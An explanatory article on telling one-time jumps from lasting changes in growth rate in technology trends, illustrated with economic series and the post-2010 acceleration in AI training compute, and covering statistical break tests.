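# Changes in the growth rate of technology trends versus one-time jumps

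## What is the difference between a jump and a bend in a technology trend?

A technology trend is a series of measurements, taken over years or centuries, of how well or how cheaply people can do some technical task. Examples include the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys and the speed of the fastest aeroplane. Many such trends keep a steady pace for decades, which is why forecasters like them, but some later depart from that pace.

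In a jump, a measure of the technology gains many years' worth of progress at once, then improves at its old pace. In a bend, the level does not change immediately, but the pace of improvement rises or falls and does not change back. A jump usually looks like the bigger event after a year or two, but a bend may look bigger after twenty years.

### Growth rates and logarithmic charts

"Pace" here means the growth rate, the proportional change per year. A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 in a year has grown by 10%, and so has one that goes from 1,000 to 1,100, although the second gained ten times as much. A quantity growing at a constant rate always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. For slow growth, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

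The approximation is inaccurate at the growth rates common in computing. A quantity that doubles every six months grows by 300% a year, and dividing 70 by 300 gives less than half the true doubling time. For fast trends, it is easier to count doublings per year. Doubling every two years is a rate of 0.5, and doubling every six months is a rate of 2.

On an ordinary chart, growth at a constant rate traces a curve that gets steeper and steeper. On a logarithmic chart, every doubling takes up the same height, so constant growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* illustrates this with British national output. Had output started at £100 billion in 1875 and doubled every 35 years, it would have reached £200 billion in 1910, £400 billion in 1945 and £1,600 billion in 2015. The actual British line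 is close to this straight path, with average growth of 2.02% a year, though it is somewhat steeper in the middle of the twentieth century. Japan's line has a bend that is visible without statistics. Japanese output grew by 8.99% a year in the 25 years after the Second World War, fast enough to double in about eight years, but has grown by 0.51% a year since 1990, a rate at which doubling takes about 136 years.

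### The equation for a broken trend

Let y(t) be the logarithm of performance at time t. Logarithms to base 2 are convenient, because one unit of y is then one doubling. A trend that grows at a constant rate follows

y(t) = a + bt

where t is time in years, a is the value of y at t = 0, and b is the growth rate in doublings per year. The doubling time is 1/b. Now suppose that the trend breaks at a date T, the breakpoint. From then on it follows one of these:

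- after a jump, y(t) = a + bt + d
- after a bend, y(t) = a + bt + c(t − T)

Here d is the size of the jump in doublings, and c is the change in the growth rate in doublings per year, so the new rate is b + c. Either can be negative. The term c(t − T) is zero at the breakpoint, so a bend changes the slope of the line there without leaving a gap. A jump leaves a gap, after which the line continues with the same slope as before.

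Statisticians in public health use the same equation, with both terms in it at once, to judge whether an event such as a new policy changed the level of some outcome, its slope or both. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, fitted it to 190 published series in the form

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + ε(t)

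D(t) is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and ε(t) is noise. The four β's correspond, in order, to a, b, d and c. Both d and c are departures from the old line extended past T. Turner and colleagues call this extended line the counterfactual. It is the weak point of every calculation of this kind because nobody can observe it.

### Four ways to break

A clear example of a jump without a bend is the crash of 1929. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled it as a sudden drop in the level of long-run American economic series. In this model, series such as output fell to a lower trend line and then grew at the same rate as before.

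For the bend alone, Perron has a case too: postwar American output, whose slope changed at the oil price shock of 1973. An upward example is the land speed record. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's search through past technologies for sudden progress, the record rises by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the arrival of jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. No single record stood more than ten years ahead of the straight line through the whole series. (Cut the series into several shorter trends and some of the records do become jumps, of 12 to 25 years. Classifications like these are seldom airtight.)

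A jump and a bend can also happen together. AI Impacts found that when the Fairey Delta 2 took the airspeed record in 1956, the record jumped 19 years ahead of its trend, and the average yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The two changes can also be in opposite directions. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) studied countries whose output had grown steadily for several decades. That period usually ended with a sudden drop in output, after which most of the countries grew at roughly double their earlier rate for many decades, until their output had passed its earlier trend.

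The fourth case is a burst, in which the growth rate rises, stays high for some years, and then falls back to its old value or below it. The record height of buildings in the ancient world is an extreme example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the record took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Five successive Egyptian pyramids then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

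In the equation, a burst is a bend that ends. If the extra growth c lasts for L years and the old rate then returns, the trend stays cL doublings above its old line, just as it would after a jump of size d = cL. During the burst, the trend has the same slope as it would after a bend, and an observer can't tell from the chart when the extra growth will end.

### Years of prior progress

Jumps in different technologies, such as ships and explosives, are easier to compare in years of progress at the trend's earlier rate than in doublings. If a trend had been growing by b doublings a year, a jump of d doublings equals d/b years of progress.

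AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example on a linear trend. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old pace, and subtracting the five years that have passed means the invention came 95 years early. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in one step scores zero and does not count as a jump. AI Impacts counts a gain of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large.

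The same division for a bend gives (c/b)(t − T) years, which is zero at the break and grows for as long as the new rate lasts. A jump stays worth d/b years, however much time passes. The two are equal when c(t − T) = d, which happens d/c years after the break.

A trend that doubles every two years has b = 0.5. If it jumps by ten years of progress, it gains five doublings at once (d = 5) and then goes on doubling every two years. If it instead starts doubling every six months from the same date, it grows by two doublings a year, 1.5 more than before (c = 1.5). The faster-growing trend catches up with the one that jumped after 5/1.5, or about 3.3, years.

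| Years after the break | Old trend (doublings) | With the jump (doublings) | With the bend (doublings) | Lead from the jump (years of prior progress) | Lead from the bend (years of prior progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

After ten years, the unbroken trend would have grown by a factor of 32. The version with the jump has doubled 10 times, a factor of about a thousand, and the version with the bend has doubled 20 times, a factor of about a million.

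Bends do not always overtake jumps. The growth rate in the example quadruples, which is a very large bend. If it had only doubled, the trend would have taken ten years to catch up with the ten-year jump. In general, a trend whose growth rate doubles needs N years to catch up with a jump worth N years. Some inventions have produced jumps worth several centuries, and a moderate bend will not catch up with one of those within any period that a planner cares about. To overtake a jump, a bend also has to last. If the faster growth in the example had stopped after 3.3 years, it would have been a burst with the same lasting effect as the ten-year jump.

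The size of a jump in years also depends on which rate counts as the prior one. Once a faster rate is established, later gains are measured against it, so the same gain equals fewer years of progress. Five doublings equal ten years of progress on a trend that doubles every two years, but two and a half years on one that doubles every six months. When to switch to the faster rate is a matter of convention. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprising gains in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend.

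### The same data on another scale

All of this assumes that a trend "carrying on as before" grows by a constant percentage. That assumption is wrong for some trends, and a different one can make a bend disappear.

American productivity is the best-studied case. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, look at total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital. On a scale where its 1947 level is 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. On a linear chart, that is a straight line with no slowdown. But the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises, from 2.5% in 1947 to half that after 40 years, when the level has doubled, and about 1% after 60 years. Economists who expected exponential growth have long puzzled over this decline. Jones and colleagues fitted both kinds of trend to the years up to 1983 and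 extended them to 2019. The straight line came close to actual productivity, while the exponential curve ended up far too high.

The number of bends in a trend therefore depends on whether growth is treated as linear or exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) treats growth in productivity and income as linear and covers Britain since 1500 and the United States since 1890 with only three breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If growth is treated as exponential, the estimated growth rates keep changing.

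The choice of curve for the past trend also affects jumps, though mostly their size. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which Grace puts at roughly 400 years of progress if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. The record sizes of British warships are better fit by a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

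A true corner in a line, where the slope changes abruptly, is still a corner on any smoothly stretched axis. A new scale can remove gradual curvature, however, which is easily mistaken for a corner when fitting two straight lines. A jump also looks different on a linear chart than on a logarithmic one. After a jump of five doublings, the percentage growth is the same as before, but every later yearly gain, in absolute units, is 32 times what it would have been. On the linear chart, the line jumps and then climbs more steeply, which a reader could fairly call a jump and a bend together. People normally use a logarithmic scale for trends that have grown by factors of thousands or millions, as those in computing have, because a linear scale would flatten everything but the last few years against the axis.

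### Level effects and growth effects

Economists call a bend a growth effect and a jump a level effect. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, defines a growth effect as a change that alters an economy's long-run growth rate, and a level effect as one that raises or lowers the long-run path without changing its slope. Robert Solow derived the standard example of a level effect in 1956. In the basic growth model, a country that saves more ends up richer but does not grow any faster in the long run.

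A growth effect corresponds to a bend, and a level effect corresponds to a jump or, because economies take time to adjust, a burst. Lucas supposes that a country removes an inefficiency that had cost it 5% of its output, an enormous improvement. If the benefit arrives over ten years, it adds half a percentage point to annual growth for those ten years and nothing afterward. Lucas complained that even sophisticated writers confused the two effects, crediting freer trade with sustained rapid growth when the theory predicted a one-time gain. The confusion is understandable because, as Sachs and Warner remark in a passage quoted in Lebre de Freitas (2024), *Economic Growth Models*, a level effect can pass for a growth effect for a long time, since real economies may need decades to adjust.

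The difference matters to people who study AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A jump in AI progress before takeoff would make it start sooner, while a lasting bend would also make it shorter.

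## What changed in the growth of AI training compute around 2012?

The clearest change in growth rate in AI is in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Until about 2010, the training compute of well-known AI systems doubled roughly every two years. Since then it has doubled roughly every six months, with no visible jump when the rate changed.

### Two growth rates

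Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the faster rate in 2018, in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, also called *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They estimated the compute used to train each of 15 prominent systems. For most of them, they counted the operations from the published design. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third. They tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition after training for five or six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs). The estimates differed by about 7%.

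Amodei and Hernandez estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. Over that period, training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three, but that is accurate enough to measure growth this large.

A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959. The compute used to train the older systems had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. The older figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, hardly show up in the series.

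Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. A typical milestone had advanced the state of the art and was notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump at the transition. It also makes almost no difference whether the break goes in 2010 or 2012:

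| Start of the fast period | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 systems) | 5.6 months (98 systems) |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 systems) | 5.7 months (91 systems) |

The doubling time of training compute fell from 21.3 months to 5.7 months, which raised growth from 0.56 to 2.1 doublings a year. In the equation for a broken trend, the old growth rate b is 0.56, the change in growth rate c is about 1.5, and the one-time jump d is roughly zero. Ten years at the new rate put compute about 15 doublings above the old trend line, a factor of roughly 40,000. Those extra doublings would have taken about 27 years at the old rate.

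Deep learning has no exact start date, so it helps that the result doesn't depend on one. AlexNet is the usual starting point, but researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs by 2006, and speech-recognition laboratories adopted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010.

The slow growth rate is estimated from only 19 systems over almost 60 years. The whole sample also favors famous, published, English-language work, which biases the estimated level of compute more than its growth rate. Adding obscure papers evenly across the decades would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, but obscure papers from the 1960s are harder to find than recent ones.

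Most of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from the choice of years. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the period that OpenAI had studied, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months.

### Why the line bent

Training compute is the hardware's price-performance (operations per second per dollar) multiplied by the dollar value of the hardware used and by how long it runs.

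training compute = price-performance × spending on hardware × training time

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates, in doublings per year, add up:

g(compute) = g(price-performance) + g(spending) + g(time)

How efficiently the chips run is a fourth factor, but it has changed little. A factor that stays constant adds nothing to the growth rate of compute. One that rises once and then stays at the new level causes a one-time jump in compute, while one that starts to rise steadily increases the growth rate, even if hardware keeps improving at the same pace.

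Before about 2012, training compute grew mostly because hardware improved. Thompson and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), found that computing power per dollar had grown about as fast as the computing power of a chip, so the cost of running AI models had stayed largely stable. With spending flat, a researcher's compute grew as fast as chips improved. This may also be why the AI winters had so little visible effect on the trend.

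Moving deep learning from ordinary processors to GPUs made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. A factor of 35 is about five doublings, or nine years of progress at the old rate. Researchers switched over several years, so the gain is spread over the start of the bend in the chart. If everyone had switched in the same month, the chart would probably show a jump.

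But switching chips once cannot keep a growth rate high for long. OpenAI attributed the sustained growth mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most projects from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs. Large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100.

Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good design, used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier. It ran 800 GPUs for 28 days. That was 400 times as many GPUs as AlexNet used, running for five times as long, and each was about 2.7 times as fast. Faster chips accounted for 1.4 of the 12.4 doublings in compute, and the rest came from using more chips for longer.

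For a larger sample, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated how fast each component has grown since 2018 among the models with the most training compute:

| Component | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 0.50 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.76 |
| Training time | 1.53× | 0.61 |
| All three together | 3.65× | 1.87 |

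The training compute of these models, measured directly, grew 4.17-fold a year, or 2.06 doublings. The combined growth of the three components is lower because Epoch AI has data on each component for a different set of models. For models with all three on record, the product of the components grew 4.27-fold a year.

Faster chips alone would have doubled compute every two years, close to the rate before 2010. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore came from using more chips and training for longer.

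The table does not show prices, and a faster chip usually costs more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of a leading training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 1.26 doublings a year. This estimate spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life, so it already includes the cost of longer training, and the only other source of compute growth to add is improvement in hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that improvement at 1.35-fold a year, or 0.43 doublings. Together these give 1.7 doublings a year, again somewhat below the measured rate, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that total.

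Training time can't grow at this pace for much longer. A developer who plans a very long run would often do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason, and that leading language models will reach this limit around 2027, give or take two years. If training time then stopped growing and nothing made up for it, the total growth in the table would fall from 1.87 doublings a year (3.65-fold) to 1.25 (2.4-fold). Developers could prevent this downward bend by adding chips faster.

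### The large models of late 2015

Sevilla and colleagues also thought they had found something close to a jump. Starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, a group of fewer than 20 "large-scale" systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as expected from earlier trends. Compute for the remaining systems kept doubling about every six months. Compute for the large-scale group grew somewhat more slowly from its higher level, doubling about every ten months. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about three years of growth at the post-2010 rate.

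The proposed cause is that large companies suddenly became willing to spend far more on a single project (one estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million). This fits the equation well, because a one-time rise in spending gives a one-time rise in compute. But Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was weak. They had picked the large-scale systems by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. A single trend that slowed slightly after 2017 was another possible reading.

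The jump mostly disappears in later data. By 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98, and had replaced the threshold with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it ranks among the ten largest to date when it comes out. The compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to about 4.2-fold after around 2018. The best-fitting trend also has a gap if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, though in 2018 rather than 2015, but a slowdown without a gap fits better if both are left out.

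The figures for these two systems have since changed too. In 2022, the accepted estimate was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current table lists 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, a ratio of almost 500. The older estimate for AlphaGo Zero may have included the simulated games that produced its training data. The table lists the first AlphaGo, from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. SNM-skip, a little-known language model, had reached 3.0 × 10²⁰ ten months earlier, so there is little gap left to explain.

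The same revision cuts OpenAI's factor of 300,000 to about 1,400. But early growth was still very fast even without AlphaGo Zero. In September 2016, Google's translation system GNMT used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling every three and a half months.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed after 2018 because scaling up had become harder. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If that is right, training compute at the frontier had a temporary period of especially fast growth in addition to a lasting increase in its growth rate.

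### Training compute and chip sales today

The faster rate has lasted about 15 years. The training compute of notable models has grown between four- and fivefold a year since 2010, according to both Epoch AI's fit to 428 models and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

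The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet less than 13 years earlier. At the pre-2010 growth rate, training compute would have grown about 150-fold over the same period.

The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because data on the leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025. The largest models are also not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how OpenAI got better results from a smaller run by putting more effort into post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than 50 times.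 Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its trend once developers learned to scale up post-training.

Growth in AI chip sales, a separate series, has slowed. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the 2023 surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold rather than 2.5-fold growth leaves sales 2.4 times as high as they would otherwise have been, which is about a year of growth at today's pace. If sales had also been growing about 2.5-fold a year before 2023, the surge was a temporary burst. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

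Compute per model can grow fivefold for a while even if chip sales grow only 2.5-fold, because sales add to a stock of chips already in use and the companies that train the largest models can take a growing share of that stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the operational total at the end of that year.

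If the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock of computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could expand little faster than chip production as a whole, and keeping up fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Without such an increase, the growth of training compute would probably slow.

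## How can a bend be told from a jump in noisy data?

The bend in AI training compute is visible without a statistical test, because the growth rate nearly quadrupled and the series includes about a hundred systems after the break. Most technology series are much shorter. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and many had only 15 or 20 yearly values. In a series that short, a few years of unusually fast improvement could be a jump, the start of a bend or chance.

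Telling a bend from a jump means estimating two terms in the broken-trend equation, the jump d and the change in growth rate c, and then checking whether noise alone could have produced the estimates. This check usually compares each estimate with its standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. When the true value is zero, an estimate is more than two standard errors from zero only about one time in twenty.

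### A break at a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the standard test for a break whose date the analyst knows beforehand. First fit one straight line to the whole series, square the distance of each point from the line, and add up the squares to get S. Then fit separate lines to the points before and after the date, which gives S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

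F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients in each line (2 for a straight line). With 40 points and no real break, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5% of the time.

A large F shows that the line changed, but either a jump or a bend could have raised it. To find out which happened, the analyst has to estimate the change in level (d) and the change in slope (c). Perron used three models for this in 1989. One has only a change in level, which suits the crash of 1929, another has only a change in slope, and the third has both.

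An analyst who tests for only one kind of change can mistake a jump for a bend, or a bend for a jump. Suppose yearly data in natural logarithms, where a change of 0.1 is about 10%, scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the old trend is already known accurately. If the series jumps by 0.5 and its growth rate stays the same, an analyst who allows only for a change in slope will typically find a bend of 0.17 a year after four years, more than four standard errors from zero. If the growth rate instead rises once, by 0.1 a year, with no jump, an analyst who allows only for a change in level will typically find a jump of 0.25 after four years, two and a half standard errors from zero.

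The version with both terms avoids these errors, but its estimates are less precise because either term could account for a run of high points. Six years after the break, the standard error of the slope change is 0.048 with both terms and 0.021 with the slope term alone.

An analyst cannot fit a second line to only one new point. Another of Chow's tests handles this situation by checking whether new points fall outside the range that the old line predicts. It can show that something has changed, but one point far above the trend might be a jump or the first year of a very steep bend, and no test can distinguish the two until more data arrive.

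### Searching for the date

People usually suspect a break because they have seen one on a chart. Hansen (1992) gives the 1974 oil shock as an example. Economists "know" that it slowed growth in many countries because growth slowed afterwards. Because they picked the date by looking at the data, they can't use the ordinary Chow test on the same data to find out whether the shock mattered.

One remedy is to run the test at every plausible date and take the largest result, as the economist Richard Quandt suggested in 1960. The largest of many results is bound to be higher than a typical one, even in a series with no break, so it needs a higher threshold. The standard theory did not apply, because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. The correct thresholds were unknown until Andrews (1993) worked them out in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown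 Change Point*.

Andrews (2003) later published more accurate tables under the same title. For a change in one coefficient at a known date, the 5% threshold is about 3.8. On this scale, an estimate two standard errors from zero scores 4. Searching the middle 70% of the series for the date raises the threshold to 8.68, or nearly three standard errors. For two coefficients, the threshold rises from about 6 to 11.72. These figures are for regressions without a time trend, so they suit a search for a shift in average yearly growth. Searching for a break in a line fitted against time requires different tables.

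The search leaves out the ends of the series, usually 15% at each end, because a line fitted to two or three points is very unreliable. In a 40-year series, this excludes the last six years, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method picks the dates that minimize the total squared error. The number of combinations of dates grows very fast, but they all draw on the same set of segments. A series of 40 points has at most 820 segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then look for the best combination.

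To decide how many breaks there are, Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum; a maximum of five is enough for most purposes. If that test finds evidence of breaks, the analyst adds breaks until another one no longer improves the fit significantly. Starting with a test for a single break is risky because it can miss a pair of breaks when the series ends up behaving as it did at the start, as it does after a burst.

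Even when a break is real, its date may be uncertain. The lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012) give the end of 1980 as the best estimate for a break in a forecasting equation for American output. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed to be reliable for small breaks, gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, when the data end.

### Comparing whole curves

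A test for breaks assumes that the alternative to a broken line is an unbroken one. To compare a broken line with a smooth curve, analysts often use an information criterion, which scores each model on its fit and charges it for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

where S is the total squared error, n is the number of points and p is the number of quantities that the model has to estimate. The lowest score wins. With 40 points, an extra quantity has to cut the squared error by about 9% to pay for itself. A bend adds two quantities, its size and its date, and so has to cut the error by about 17%. A jump and a bend at the same date add three and have to cut it by about 24%. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln n with 2, which lowers the price of each extra quantity to about 5% and makes it easier to "find" a break.

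Casini and Perron report that repeated testing counted breaks more accurately in simulations than information criteria did. But information criteria can rank any set of curves, and Epoch AI used them to compare eight curves for the recent growth of AI capabilities.

A harder test is to fit each model to the early part of the series and see which one best predicts the later part. Jones and colleagues compared linear with exponential growth in American productivity this way. A model with unnecessary breaks fits the early data well but tends to forecast badly because it has fitted the noise.

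Farmer and Lafond did this on a large scale. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement. From each past date in the remaining 53 series, they forecast later costs using only the five most recent yearly changes, which produced 8,212 forecasts. Some of the series had clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. On average, starting from the latest cost and continuing at the average recent rate gave better forecasts than fitting a line through the past and extending it. This matters for detecting bends because the two methods assume different kinds of noise.

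### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Fitting a line makes sense if deviations from it fade:

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

Here e(t) is independent noise each year, so if performance is 0.2 above the line this year, the best guess for next year is still the line.

Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + n(t)

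The shock n(t) is permanent. If performance rises 0.2 more than expected this year, every later forecast also rises by 0.2. Each shock is a small jump, so a series of this kind jumps every year. With yearly shocks of 0.2, performance after ten years will typically be about 0.63 away from its original line, or nearly a factor of two, even though the underlying growth rate has not changed.

It is often impossible to tell whether the shocks to a series are permanent or fade. Farmer and Lafond's series are mostly too short for the usual tests, though their forecast errors were consistent with permanent shocks. Perron found that breaks can also mislead these tests, even when there are plenty of data. If a series has fading noise and one break, and the analyst ignores the break, the series stays on one side of the fitted line for years at a time, just as it would after a permanent shock. Once Perron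 allowed for a drop in level in 1929, 11 out of 14 long-run American series that had seemed to have permanent shocks turned out to have fading ones.

The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the evidence for a break depends on the type of noise, and the evidence about the noise depends on whether there was a break. Perron's conclusion holds only if we treat 1929 and 1973 as outside events, unlike the ordinary shocks of other years.

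Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that work with either kind of noise. One of them calculates a result from the series and another from its yearly changes, then averages the two with weights that depend on which kind of noise the data resemble.

### How long does a bend take to confirm?

Suppose a technology has a long, well-known trend with yearly noise of 0.2, and its growth rate rises by 0.1 in a year the analyst knows. How many years of new data are needed before the expected estimate of the bend is two standard errors from zero?

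If shocks are permanent, the natural estimate of the bend is the average yearly change since the break, minus the old growth rate. Its standard error after n years is 0.2/√n, so a bend of 0.1 is twice the standard error after 16 years. By then, performance is about five times what the old trend would have given. Allowing for a jump in the break year adds one year to the wait, because that year's change has to be discarded.

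With fading noise, the analyst can fit a line to the new points, and the precision of its slope improves much faster because the points spread out over time. If the new line may start at any level, so that a jump is possible, the standard error of its slope is

0.2 / √[n(n² − 1)/12]

which falls below 0.05 after 6 years. If the new line has to join the old one, the standard error is

0.2 / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6]

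and 4 years are enough. The extra two years are the price of separating a bend from a jump.

| Kind of noise | Bend of 0.2 a year | Bend of 0.1 a year | Bend of 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shocks | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
| Fading noise, jump allowed | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Fading noise, lines must join | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |

A jump of 1.0, which multiplies performance by 2.7, is five times the yearly noise and stands out in the first year with either kind of noise. Determining whether a bend came with it takes as long as it would have without the jump, so for years after a big jump, a jump alone and a jump with a bend may both fit the data.

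With fading noise, averaging the new points gradually reveals even a small jump of 0.3, as long as the growth rate has stayed the same. With permanent shocks, a jump of that size is only one and a half times a normal yearly shock, and later data can never make it stand out.

These waiting times are optimistic. At 16 years, the expected estimate only reaches two standard errors, so noise would hide the bend about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 32 years. If the analyst also had to search for the date of the bend, Andrews's threshold would raise the 16-year wait to about 35 years. Farmer and Lafond also found that a shock tends to be followed by more movement in the same direction, which makes the wait even longer.

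Confirming a bend also requires a precise estimate of the old trend. With permanent shocks and only 20 years of earlier data, it would take 80 years. With 16 years of earlier data or fewer, the change in growth rate would never reach two standard errors on average, because the old growth rate is too uncertain. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series are about that short. With fading noise, 20 years of earlier data are enough, and confirming the bend while allowing for a jump still takes 6 years.

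How hard it is to detect a bend in a real technology's trend depends on the size of the bend compared with the noise. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have noisier costs. Transistor costs fell by about 0.5 a year, with noise of 0.24, while the cost of American milk fell by 0.02 a year, with noise of 0.02. On their fitted line, a technology that improves by 0.5 a year typically has noise of about 0.4. If its shocks are permanent, it takes about three years to confirm that its growth rate has doubled, but about ten to confirm that it has risen by half. So the large bends that matter most for planning can be detected in a reasonable time, but moderate ones usually can't.

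Economists had to wait like this in the 1990s. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, as Van Norden (2010) recounts in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, but one economist with data up to late 1998 still thought it too early to say whether 25 years of slow growth had ended. Forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. At about the same time, formal tests found a significant break, and by 2001 Hansen, in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, could date it to the mid-1990s.

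Van Norden also simulated how quickly a test designed for recent breaks would detect a change in Canadian productivity growth, which had averaged 1.4% a year. The test took up to five years to detect a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points, half the average rate, even in the half of simulations where detection was fastest. It detected a change of 1.4 points within two years in slightly more than half of the simulations.

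### Common mistakes

Choosing the technology after seeing the data creates a similar problem to choosing the break that way, but it is less obvious. Someone who tests 20 unbroken trends at the 5% level should expect to find one false break. If they report only that trend, readers can't know about the other 19. Fixing the list of technologies and the method before looking at the data prevents this.

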